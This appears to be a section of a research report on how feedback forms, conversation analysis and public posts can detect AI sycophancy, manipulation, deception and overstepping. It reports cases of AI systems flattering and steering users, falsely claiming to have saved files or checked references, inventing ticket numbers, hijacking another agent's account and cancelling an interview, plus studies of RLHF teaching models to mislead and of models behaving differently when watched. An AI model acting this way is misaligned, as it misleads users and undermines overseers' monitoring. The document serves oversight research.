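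A company can add misalignment without making the list longer. Frik and colleagues suggest merging the three presets for bias, offensiveness and harm into two, called "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". They also suggest merging the legal and privacy presets into one. Those changes would free two places on a list of eight. "Other" would take one, leaving room for a preset such as "Just agreed with me".

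A merged category such as "Offensive or biased" is easier for users, but a company that wants to track bias separately would have to read the complaints. The same would be true of a broad preset for misalignment. "Acted against my interests" might cover flattery, guilt trips and unauthorised purchases, and a developer couldn't tell from the count which of them had increased. A developer with room for only one more option would probably find a narrow preset for the behaviour it is most worried about more useful.

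The best list also depends on the product. Most of the eBay participants who saw lists tailored to a particular feature found them more relevant than a general list, though they thought the general list was good enough. A companion app could include "Pressured me to stay", which would be pointless on a coding agent, where "Changed something I didn't ask it to" could take its place. Frik and colleagues point out that a standard list makes it easier to compare features, so a company could keep five or six presets the same everywhere and vary the rest.

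The researchers' advice to keep rare presets covers only what they call responsible AI, meaning concerns such as harm, bias and offensive content, because even a few reports of these can be important. A product team could follow this advice and still delete a sycophancy preset, since flattery isn't obviously harmful, biased or offensive. But even a few reports of misalignment can be important too.

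Moving popular presets to the top, as has been recommended, could slightly distort the counts. Kalton and Schuman report that people who read a list of options tend to favour the first one a little. If "inaccurate" moves to the top because it is popular, people may choose it even more often, and a sycophancy preset near the bottom may lose a few reports. The effect is probably too small to worry about unless a company changes the order just before it compares two models.

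The objection is convincing against a list of 15 presets with a separate entry for every kind of misalignment, but much weaker against replacing one or two vague or overlapping presets with specific ones.

### Presets added to live products

Companies sometimes add a preset for a new complaint. ChatGPT's list, for example, gained an option for laziness. Frik and colleagues quote a preset called "Being lazy" as an example of unclear wording, because the form doesn't explain what makes an AI's output lazy. A user might choose it when ChatGPT gives a short answer, leaves half of a program for the user to write or refuses a tedious task.

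"Being lazy" is vague, but it is a useful precedent because it lets users complain about the model's behavior in a word they already used. The student with the 40 references could choose it, since her assistant opened only six of the articles. But the label covers the skipped work and not the false claim to have done it, and a developer who saw more people choosing it might train the model to write longer answers. How often people chose the option, and what they meant by it, is unconfirmed.

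Twitter began testing an "It's misleading" option for reporting posts in 2021, and Facebook has had an option for false news. These labels resemble the "misleading" preset that the eBay participants liked, but people use them to judge what someone else has posted in public. They may report a post because they dislike the author's politics or want the platform to remove it, whereas a person who reports a chatbot for misleading them about a used car isn't trying to silence an opponent.

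## Whether users notice and object to the behaviour

A preset feedback category for sycophancy collects complaints only from users who notice that the chatbot is flattering them and object to it. Researchers have tested in experiments whether users notice and whether they object, and on average participants liked the flattering chatbot better.

### How people rate sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster did. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants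 that a human had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't.

The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed each answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, human or AI reply (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
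|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The sycophantic advice made people more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise, and they rated its quality 9% to 15% higher. The difference is modest, so some people presumably preferred the critical reply. But if thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, flattery will get slightly more thumbs-up than honest criticism.

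Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A user who sees it that way has no reason to look for a preset feedback option about flattery.

The experiments compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore arise because people dislike being told off.

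In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be very sycophantic, and left the fourth without special instructions as a baseline. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the very sycophantic version 8.7%.

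Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and 198 others each used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

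The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small difference would have been hard to detect. Adding flattery may do little to raise users' approval of a model, though removing existing flattery could lower it, and a more honest model might attract more complaints under "style or tone".

### Whether people recognise what is happening

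People can fail to object to a behaviour because they haven't noticed it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two badly performing models. Each student used two chatbots, one that went along with their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, but 71% didn't notice its sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable.

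The study is small and was deliberately limited to people who knew little about the task. But people often ask a chatbot for help because they know little about the subject. Maria saw the problem with her café plan only after her brother pointed it out.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed sycophancy, either from flattering words or by giving the chatbot bad arguments and watching it agree. They responded by asking for honesty, phrasing questions neutrally or telling ChatGPT to act as a critical professional. These are sensible ways to get a better answer, but OpenAI doesn't learn about the problem unless the user also sends feedback.

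Manipulation is also easy to miss. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal problems. One group talked to a neutral assistant, a second to an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third to one that also had a set of psychological tactics.

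In the personal scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. Yet between 75.6% and 86.8% of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, depending on the assistant and the type of decision.

Some participants brought up hidden motives without being asked. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% did so after talking to the simpler manipulative assistant and 28.9% after talking to the one with tactics. In the personal scenarios the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, and 2.5% of people who had used the neutral assistant suspected it too. These unprompted remarks are probably a better guide to what users would report on thumbs-down forms than answers to a direct question, because nobody asks chatbot users whether a message was manipulative.

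Even asking users a direct question doesn't help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book that they would receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling most participants. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

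Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% of those who had used the persuasive chatbot said yes, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. But when it wasn't told to hide its intent, about 80% of the books that the participants who noticed named as promoted were sponsored. A preset feedback category for manipulation might therefore collect few but fairly accurate reports.

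### An experiment with a flag on every message

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a feedback form. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to misbehave at ten fixed points by flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, slipping in an unrelated topic or encouraging something harmful. Participants could click a small flag on any message that seemed manipulative.

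Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged none of the ten messages. People flagged the flattering messages 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestions in them 77.0% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five behaviours. They most often flagged claims of human memories, such as remembering the smell of bread, but still only 14.0% of the time.

The flattery was mild, usually a compliment on the user's taste followed by a suggestion, and many people wouldn't call that manipulation. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 51 messages that were supposed to contain one of the behaviours, and each judged that six did not. The 4.0% is therefore a poor estimate for a chatbot that flatters users heavily.

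Two groups of 30 read definitions of all five behaviours before they started. They flagged about 10% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% in the group that got no help. The groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance. A preset called "Just agreed with me" might similarly teach users to look out for flattery, though people missed most of the manipulative messages even after reading the definitions.

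Another group saw a dismissible warning whenever monitoring software detected manipulation. These participants followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without help, but flagged only 4.3% of the messages. Some evidently became more careful without reporting anything. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that the software had already caught.

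### Catching a lie

Users would have to be suspicious to catch a chatbot lying, and even suspicious users may miss it. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players question two AI agents and try to identify the one deceiving them. Over three days in Italy, members of the public completed 415 sessions and picked correctly 56.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The deceptive agent's answers were shorter, more hedged and less helpful, but players didn't use these clues.

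These players knew that one of the agents was lying. The student who asked an assistant to check 40 references had no such warning, and "I found no errors" was the answer she hoped for. Her best chance of catching the lie was to look at which articles the assistant had opened, because nothing in its answer suggested that it was false.

### What happens when models train on approval

If people approve of answers that mislead them, a model that learns from their approval may learn to mislead. Two papers from 2024 showed this in experiments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al.) found that training on human approval made a model better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, but no more likely to be right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al.) found that models trained on feedback from simulated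 users learned to manipulate the users who would reward manipulation, while behaving normally with others.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with a less dramatic result. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, for example by deciding whether the user was right in a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. A preference model, which predicts the response people would prefer and supplies a reward during training, then chose from increasingly large sets of these responses. Choosing from more responses made little difference to how often the chosen one took over the user's judgement.

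That preference model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it applied a stricter standard than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. It neither pushed Claude towards such responses nor discouraged them. The older results are perhaps best read as a warning about giving user approval too much weight, a problem OpenAI ran into with a real product in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

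Earlier sections mentioned the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's account shows how it got past every check.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable responses.

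OpenAI then ran its standard evaluations on the model, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the approval process.

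OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few experts' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users shared examples of the model's extravagant praise on social media, while OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how much the public complaints contributed to the decision, or whether thumbs-down ratings rose.

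### What a sycophancy preset could have changed

OpenAI admits that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. A preset could have been one of those signals, because a model can please most users while annoying a growing minority for a specific reason. Suppose 10,000 people rate the old model and 10,000 rate the new one. Thumbs-up ratings rise from 8,000 to 8,300, but among the thumbs-down ratings, selections of "Just agreed with me" rise from 10 to 60. The preset would show that the new model was more sycophantic even though its overall rating had improved.

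A preset that named sycophancy might also have helped the expert testers, who noticed a change and described it as tone and style. An ordinary user with a typical category list would probably have picked the same description. The preset could have prompted someone to ask whether the new tone was a symptom of sycophancy.

The preset would have needed enough data to be useful, though. In the invented example in the section on category counts, users chose the sycophancy preset about once for every 2,000 sycophantic responses. If an A/B test produced 20,000 such responses from the old model and 60,000 from the new one, the preset would get about 10 selections for the old model and 30 for the new one, which is enough to prompt an investigation. With a twentieth as many responses, the expected counts would be 0.5 and 1.5, too few to conclude anything from. OpenAI says only that its test had a small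 number of users.

A preset feedback category also couldn't have affected pleased users, who clicked thumbs-up or nothing and so never saw the reasons for a negative rating. It wouldn't have fixed the reward signal either, if that signal used only whether the rating was up or down.

A preset for sycophancy might not have changed the decision to launch either. OpenAI's paid testers had already given a warning, and it launched anyway because the users in the test were happy. A few dozen complaints under a new preset would have been easier to count than a tester's feeling, but OpenAI could have objected to them on the same grounds. It later promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early and give feedback directly. Under those rules, a jump in sycophancy complaints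 would have had a much better chance of stopping the launch.

### Approval and regret in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. They called these risks "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether any harm followed.

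According to Anthropic's summary, an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, moral judgements in 1 in 2,100 and actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

The categories only loosely match the four behaviours in this report. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs. In one pattern, it told people "CONFIRMED" when they described ordinary events as proof of a plot against them. But many users asked Claude to judge their partner or write their messages, and it did. Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive victims of manipulation.

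In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three risks.

The results were different when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Some users sent a message Claude had written for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or moral judgements received a lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But people who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations higher than average, and most of them hadn't realised that anything was wrong.

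The comparison is between different conversations, so it doesn't track whether individual users changed their minds. The researchers could also recognise regret only if the user expressed it to Claude. Someone who regrets a message to an ex-partner may well never mention it, so the study can't show how often regret leads to a complaint. But the findings fit the idea that some users who approve at first would give a different rating later.

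In the study, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, possibly because Claude made fewer basic mistakes and people sent less feedback about them. A preset's share of the forms could rise for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 forms are about sycophancy. If a better model halves all the other complaints, the same 1,000 reports make up about 2% of the forms instead of 1%, although the model is no more sycophantic. Dividing by the number of forms corrects for an outage, as an earlier section explained, but a developer also needs to look at the raw count.

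### Which behaviours users are likely to notice

The noticing rate in the formula for category counts probably differs a lot between the four behaviours. The figures in the table come from very different tasks, so they rank the behaviours only roughly.

| Behaviour | What the user can see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praise or agreement, which may be welcome | Participants flagged 4% of mildly flattering messages (Poonsiriwong and colleagues); 29% of novices noticed a sycophantic chatbot (Bo and colleagues) |
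| Manipulation | Pressure or one-sided advice | 8% to 29% mentioned hidden motives unprompted (Sabour and colleagues); 15% to 22% reported steering when asked (Salvi and colleagues) |
| Deception | Often nothing until they check | Players who knew that one of two agents was lying picked it 57% of the time (*RogueAI*) |
| Overstepping | Sometimes a missing file or a changed calendar | No experiment here measured it, but users report it publicly |

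Users probably notice overstepping more often than the other three behaviours, because it can cause damage that somebody will find. The office manager whose agent cancelled a job interview will hear about it from the candidate even if the agent doesn't tell her. She is also unlikely to be pleased, whereas a user who notices flattery may enjoy it.

But some overstepping, such as reading a private file, leaves no visible damage, and an agent can lie to hide what it did. In the earlier example, the programmer might never have found the edit to the configuration file if the system had still started.

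Users don't notice successful deception at the time, since a user who sees through a false statement hasn't been deceived. How often they notice it therefore depends on what they find out later. If a chatbot falsely claims to have tested a program, the user may find out within minutes, when the program crashes. Someone who bought a used car after a misleading answer might learn about its accidents from a mechanic a year later, or never.

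Sycophancy and manipulation are harder to rank. Crude versions of both are easy to spot. An assistant that used psychological tactics made people more suspicious about purchases than a simpler one did, although it was no better at changing their decisions.

A developer therefore shouldn't directly compare the counts for different presets. Suppose a model oversteps 10,000 times and deceives users 10,000 times, and users notice half of the oversteps and 1% of the deceptions. Even if everyone who notices complains, the developer will get 5,000 reports of overstepping and 100 of deception. A team that assigned its engineers according to these totals would neglect deception, although it happened just as often.

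### Late and revised reports

Most forms ask for a judgement as soon as the response appears, which is the worst time to ask about deception and often a bad time to ask about flattery. A user whose chatbot calls her plan visionary might well click thumbs-up, but a week later, after talking to her brother, she might click thumbs-down and be able to explain why.

A developer could let users reopen an old conversation, change their rating and choose a reason such as "I found out later that this was wrong". The form should accept a complaint about the whole conversation, because users may not remember which message misled them. The developer should also keep both ratings with their dates. A thumbs-up that becomes a thumbs-down a week later is much more informative than either rating alone, because it suggests that the response was appealing but bad.

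The developer would need to count late reports under the model version that produced the response. If Maria complains in July about advice from June, and a new model came out in between, counting her complaint by the date she sent it would attribute it to the wrong model.

Few users would come back on their own, however, so a company could ask a random sample of users a week or a month later whether the advice had turned out to be good. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. A random sample would also include people who were satisfied at first, so the company could estimate how many of them changed their minds.

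Asking users about earlier conversations could be intrusive. Someone who asked about a divorce or an illness may not want a chatbot to bring it up again, so the company would have to leave out sensitive topics or ask for permission first. Either choice would exclude some of the conversations in which bad advice matters most.

Users can also misjudge a response in hindsight. If Maria's café fails because the road to the village floods, she may wrongly blame the chatbot's advice, and if it succeeds by luck, she may forgive the flattery. A late report is better evidence when the user has learned a fact about the response itself, such as that the assistant opened only six articles, than when the user knows only that things turned out badly.

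Some people won't object even when they know they were steered. After the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% had kept the book the first time. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, that share fell by only about five percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have resented the steering and liked the book anyway, and a form that measures only satisfaction wouldn't separate their opinion of the steering from their opinion of the book.

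Delayed reports would also have arrived too late to help with the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw four days after the rollout started. They would be more useful for problems that develop more slowly, and for training. A reward based on what users think after a week would still favour some bad advice, but Maria's rating would count against the flattery instead of for it.

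## What free text, conversation analysis and public reports add

A developer usually has more information than the preset reason a user selects. When Maria complains about her café plan, the company also receives the conversation, so it can see that the chatbot praised an impossible estimate, whichever reason she ticked. It can also look for the same fault in conversations that nobody rated. If a language model sorts conversations more reliably than annoyed users do, the user's choice of label may matter very little.

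This reply answers much of the criticism of presets. The student whose assistant claimed to have checked 40 references may never find out that it opened only six, but the record shows it. The record helps only if someone checks whether the assistant's claims match its actions, however. OpenAI had the conversations from its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but no measure of sycophancy to apply to them.

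### Sorting what users write

The text box is the easiest place to start, because the user has already described the problem. To count the comments, someone has to group them first. They can draft categories, apply them to the comments and revise any that don't fit. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, used this method on remarks from three workshops. They drafted categories from 23 papers, with some help from language models, and revised them after participants had commented. Two reviewers then sorted the remarks. A developer could sort complaints the same way and add a category for flattery without changing the feedback form.

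A language model can apply such a list to far more comments than people can read. Software can also group comments by meaning without a list. "Stop agreeing with everything I say" and "what a yes-man" belong in the same group even though they share no words, and a search for "flattery" would find neither.

It isn't yet known what this would reveal in thumbs-down comments, but Zhang, Uddin and colleagues found false claims among issues labelled simply "bug", which is encouraging. Free text also seems to work well alongside presets. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues that compared simple ratings, written comments and multiple-choice reasons as feedback for improving a model, and found that combining them worked best.

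The main weakness of written comments is that few people leave them, as the 2023 survey of ChatGPT users showed. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues, citing another paper, add that people may not report a problem if it takes too much work or they don't know they can. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, though they fit the survey. If they are right, comments are a poor way to find flattery, because users who are won over by it are happy and so less likely to comment.

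### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, doesn't need a complaint. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps, which would treat Maria's conversation roughly like this:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet. For Maria, the answer might be "review a business plan for a café".
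2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together.
3. Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details. Maria's group might be "Give feedback on small business plans".
4. Claude helps arrange the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones.
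5. Staff browse the result as a map or a tree.

For ordinary research, Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the summaries for private information. Staff see the groups but not the conversations. In safety investigations, a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers estimated that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, a company could sort the 500,000 forms a week in the earlier example for about $244, although long agent sessions would cost more.

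Clio has found problems that users were unlikely to report. For instance, Anthropic's automatic safety filters often missed sexually explicit translations, and people don't complain about getting a translation they asked for. The filters also wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it knew it couldn't predict every risk.

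These examples mostly describe what users were trying to do, which is a problem for a case like Maria's. Clio would probably group her conversation correctly with other business plans, including ones where Claude gave honest criticism, and the group's title would not mention flattery. Clio can reveal topics that nobody thought of, but the facet limits what kinds of unexpected patterns it can find.

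### Asking about the model's behaviour

A facet can also be about the model. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups write their own questions for the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Claude answers the question for every conversation in the sample, and the system counts the answers.

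The big advantage over a preset is that the sample is random, so the noticing rate and the reporting rate drop out of the formula for category counts. If the share of conversations with any pushback halves when a new model comes out, the developer can see the change even if users don't. METR, one of the three groups, made this kind of comparison with a sample of Claude Code sessions from just before and after a model release, though it was studying how people used the tool. A fall in pushback wouldn't prove that the model had become sycophantic, since users may have had better ideas that month, but it would be a good reason to read some conversations.

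Such an analysis can also find faults behind a thumbs-up, as the disempowerment study in the previous section did.

The results depend on Claude's accuracy as a judge rather than on how often users notice problems. The 94% accuracy figure applies to topics, and Anthropic warns that its published figures don't cover questions about model behaviour. It also warns that Claude tends to judge behaviour too harshly. For example, Claude may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence".

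If researchers ask Claude what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault in every one, however small. Anthropic recommends giving Claude an option such as "nothing notable".

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 250 of 250,000 conversations contain serious flattery, and Claude flags all 250 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That adds about 2,500 false alarms, so only 9% of the flagged conversations contain serious flattery. The invented sycophancy preset was equally unreliable with 5,000 stray clicks a week. As with presets, a developer can estimate the error by having people check a sample, and still needs to do so when the judge is a language model.

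The open-ended groups are less suitable for counting. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A complaint about both flattery and false figures could therefore be recorded under just one of those problems, as on a single-choice form. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open-ended groups for understanding what those categories contain.

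Classifying conversations afterwards therefore still requires a category list, which moves from the feedback form to the developer's questions. The developer can change the list more easily there and apply it to old conversations, but will still leave out sycophancy if they haven't thought of it.

### What the transcript leaves out

Some faults become visible only after the conversation ends. The agent that cancelled a job interview did so openly, and its log may look like competent scheduling, but the office manager knows the candidate had taken a day off work for the interview. Likewise, Maria's conversation doesn't show whether she signed the lease. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't observe how conversations affect the world or determine what a user intended.

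A user's complaint can supply context missing from the conversation. Whether a compliment was unwelcome or an edit unauthorised can depend on something the user first mentions in the feedback form.

Clio is also unsuited to finding rare behaviour. Something that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the privacy rules would probably remove it from the results because the group would be too small. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare behaviour from outside researchers. A user's written feedback, such as an angry comment about a deleted database, could reach the developer without meeting any such minimum.

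The samples for the outside researchers excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and anyone using Claude through its programming interface. Many agents run there, so overstepping could be more common in the excluded data than in the samples.

As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find a behaviour doesn't prove it is absent. Deception is a particular worry, and the NIST report lists it as a barrier to monitoring because a model might act cooperatively when it detects that someone is watching.

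### Complaints posted on X

Developers control all the records discussed so far, but outsiders can collect complaints that users publish themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, did this with posts on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, or covert but not clearly misaligned.

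The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot, and scheming had to explain the behaviour better than an ordinary mistake did. The researchers then merged posts about the same event.

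| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Many of the incidents would fit this report's definitions of deception and overstepping. In one, a coding agent said it had saved files to disk and confirmed this twice when the user asked, but it hadn't saved them. In another, Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. In a third, an agent that had lost access to a Discord chat server took over another agent's account to keep posting.

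The evidence varies from incident to incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Two experts scored 52 test posts, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is reassuring, but the researchers chose the test posts partly to include good examples. Wrongly passing one in 1,000 of the 183,420 posts would add about 180 to the 895.

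The collection also depends heavily on who posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X has many technology professionals, that employees may be unable to share transcripts, and that people prefer to post dramatic cases. The search would have missed a complaint like issue 26533, whose writer had deleted the conversation and had no screenshots. The collection has a category list too. The researchers' ten behaviours include strategic deception and power-seeking but not sycophancy, so flattery is less likely to be recorded.

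Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, about 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. The difference suggests that an increase in general online discussion doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. But the researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents or better reporting could explain it, and they have no count of conversations in which nothing went wrong.

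The centre has since continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) confirms that it still relies on users' posts on X. July's count was nearly double June's, but June's was only about half the 319 incidents recorded in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the method changed, the count can fall sharply as well as rise, so one month's increase is hard to interpret.

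### Categories in public incident records

Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, and these often start from news stories. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, fewer than half as many as the observatory recorded in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases there. Journalists rarely report that an assistant lied about saving a file, and they are even less likely to report that one flattered a user about a café plan.

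Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) in the OECD's AI incident monitor covers the centre's nearly 700 cases together, so counting entries would treat them as one incident.

It is unconfirmed whether the fixed categories in these databases name deception or loss of control. If they don't, a word search can still find relevant entries. For example, it would find the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which has "loss of control" in its title and mentions systems that lied in its summary. Language models can also add categories to reports later. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that sorts reports from the AI Incident Database using five sets of categories, and a pilot study that compared eight models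 with expert reviewers.

California has a public reporting channel under SB 53, its law on advanced AI. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the law mentions loss of control, but the categories on the public form are unconfirmed. Even if the form lists loss of control, users would be more likely to associate the term with an agent that ignores commands to stop than with a chatbot that agrees too much.

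These behaviours are easy to name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs for organisations to monitor, including scheming, manipulation and deception. But the report's definition of deception requires a systematic pattern, which a user can't establish from one false answer.

People may also not know where to report a model's behaviour. One participant in the NIST workshops said this was still unclear, as opposed to where to report an ordinary security flaw. Another thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage.

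### Who publishes the totals

It is unconfirmed whether any developer publishes the category counts from its thumbs-down form. The NIST report gives reasons to expect developers to be reluctant, since participants said that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. A high count for "the AI lied" would also bring bad press, even for a company with an unusually good form.

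Anthropic has published the outputs that the three outside research teams received, including descriptions of groups of conversations and the number of conversations in each. The researchers chose the questions and were free to publish unflattering findings, but they never saw the conversations. Anthropic also reviewed the results first. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation groups in each study, along with one question that had misleading results. Anthropic says it shared most findings about misuse but withheld details of how users got around its safeguards.

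That is more than outsiders usually get, but they still can't check whether a conversation labelled sycophantic really was sycophantic. Anyone can look at a screenshot posted on X and disagree with the poster's description of it.

### Using the records together

| Record | Cost | Coverage | Main bias | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presets | Very low | Faults that users notice and report | The options on the list | The developer |
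| Free text | Low with a language model, high with human readers | Any fault a user can describe, but from fewer users | Keen and unhappy users | The developer |
| Conversation analysis | About $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, plus human checks | Conversations with or without a complaint | The developer's questions and the judge's errors | The developer, and outsiders if it shares totals |
| Public posts | Nothing for the developer, but researchers must collect and sort them | Cases with a screenshot or chat link | Dramatic cases and technical users | Anyone |

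Conversation analysis is the best of the four methods for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs, provided people check the judge's results. A company that does this well has much less need for a sycophancy preset to count cases of sycophancy.

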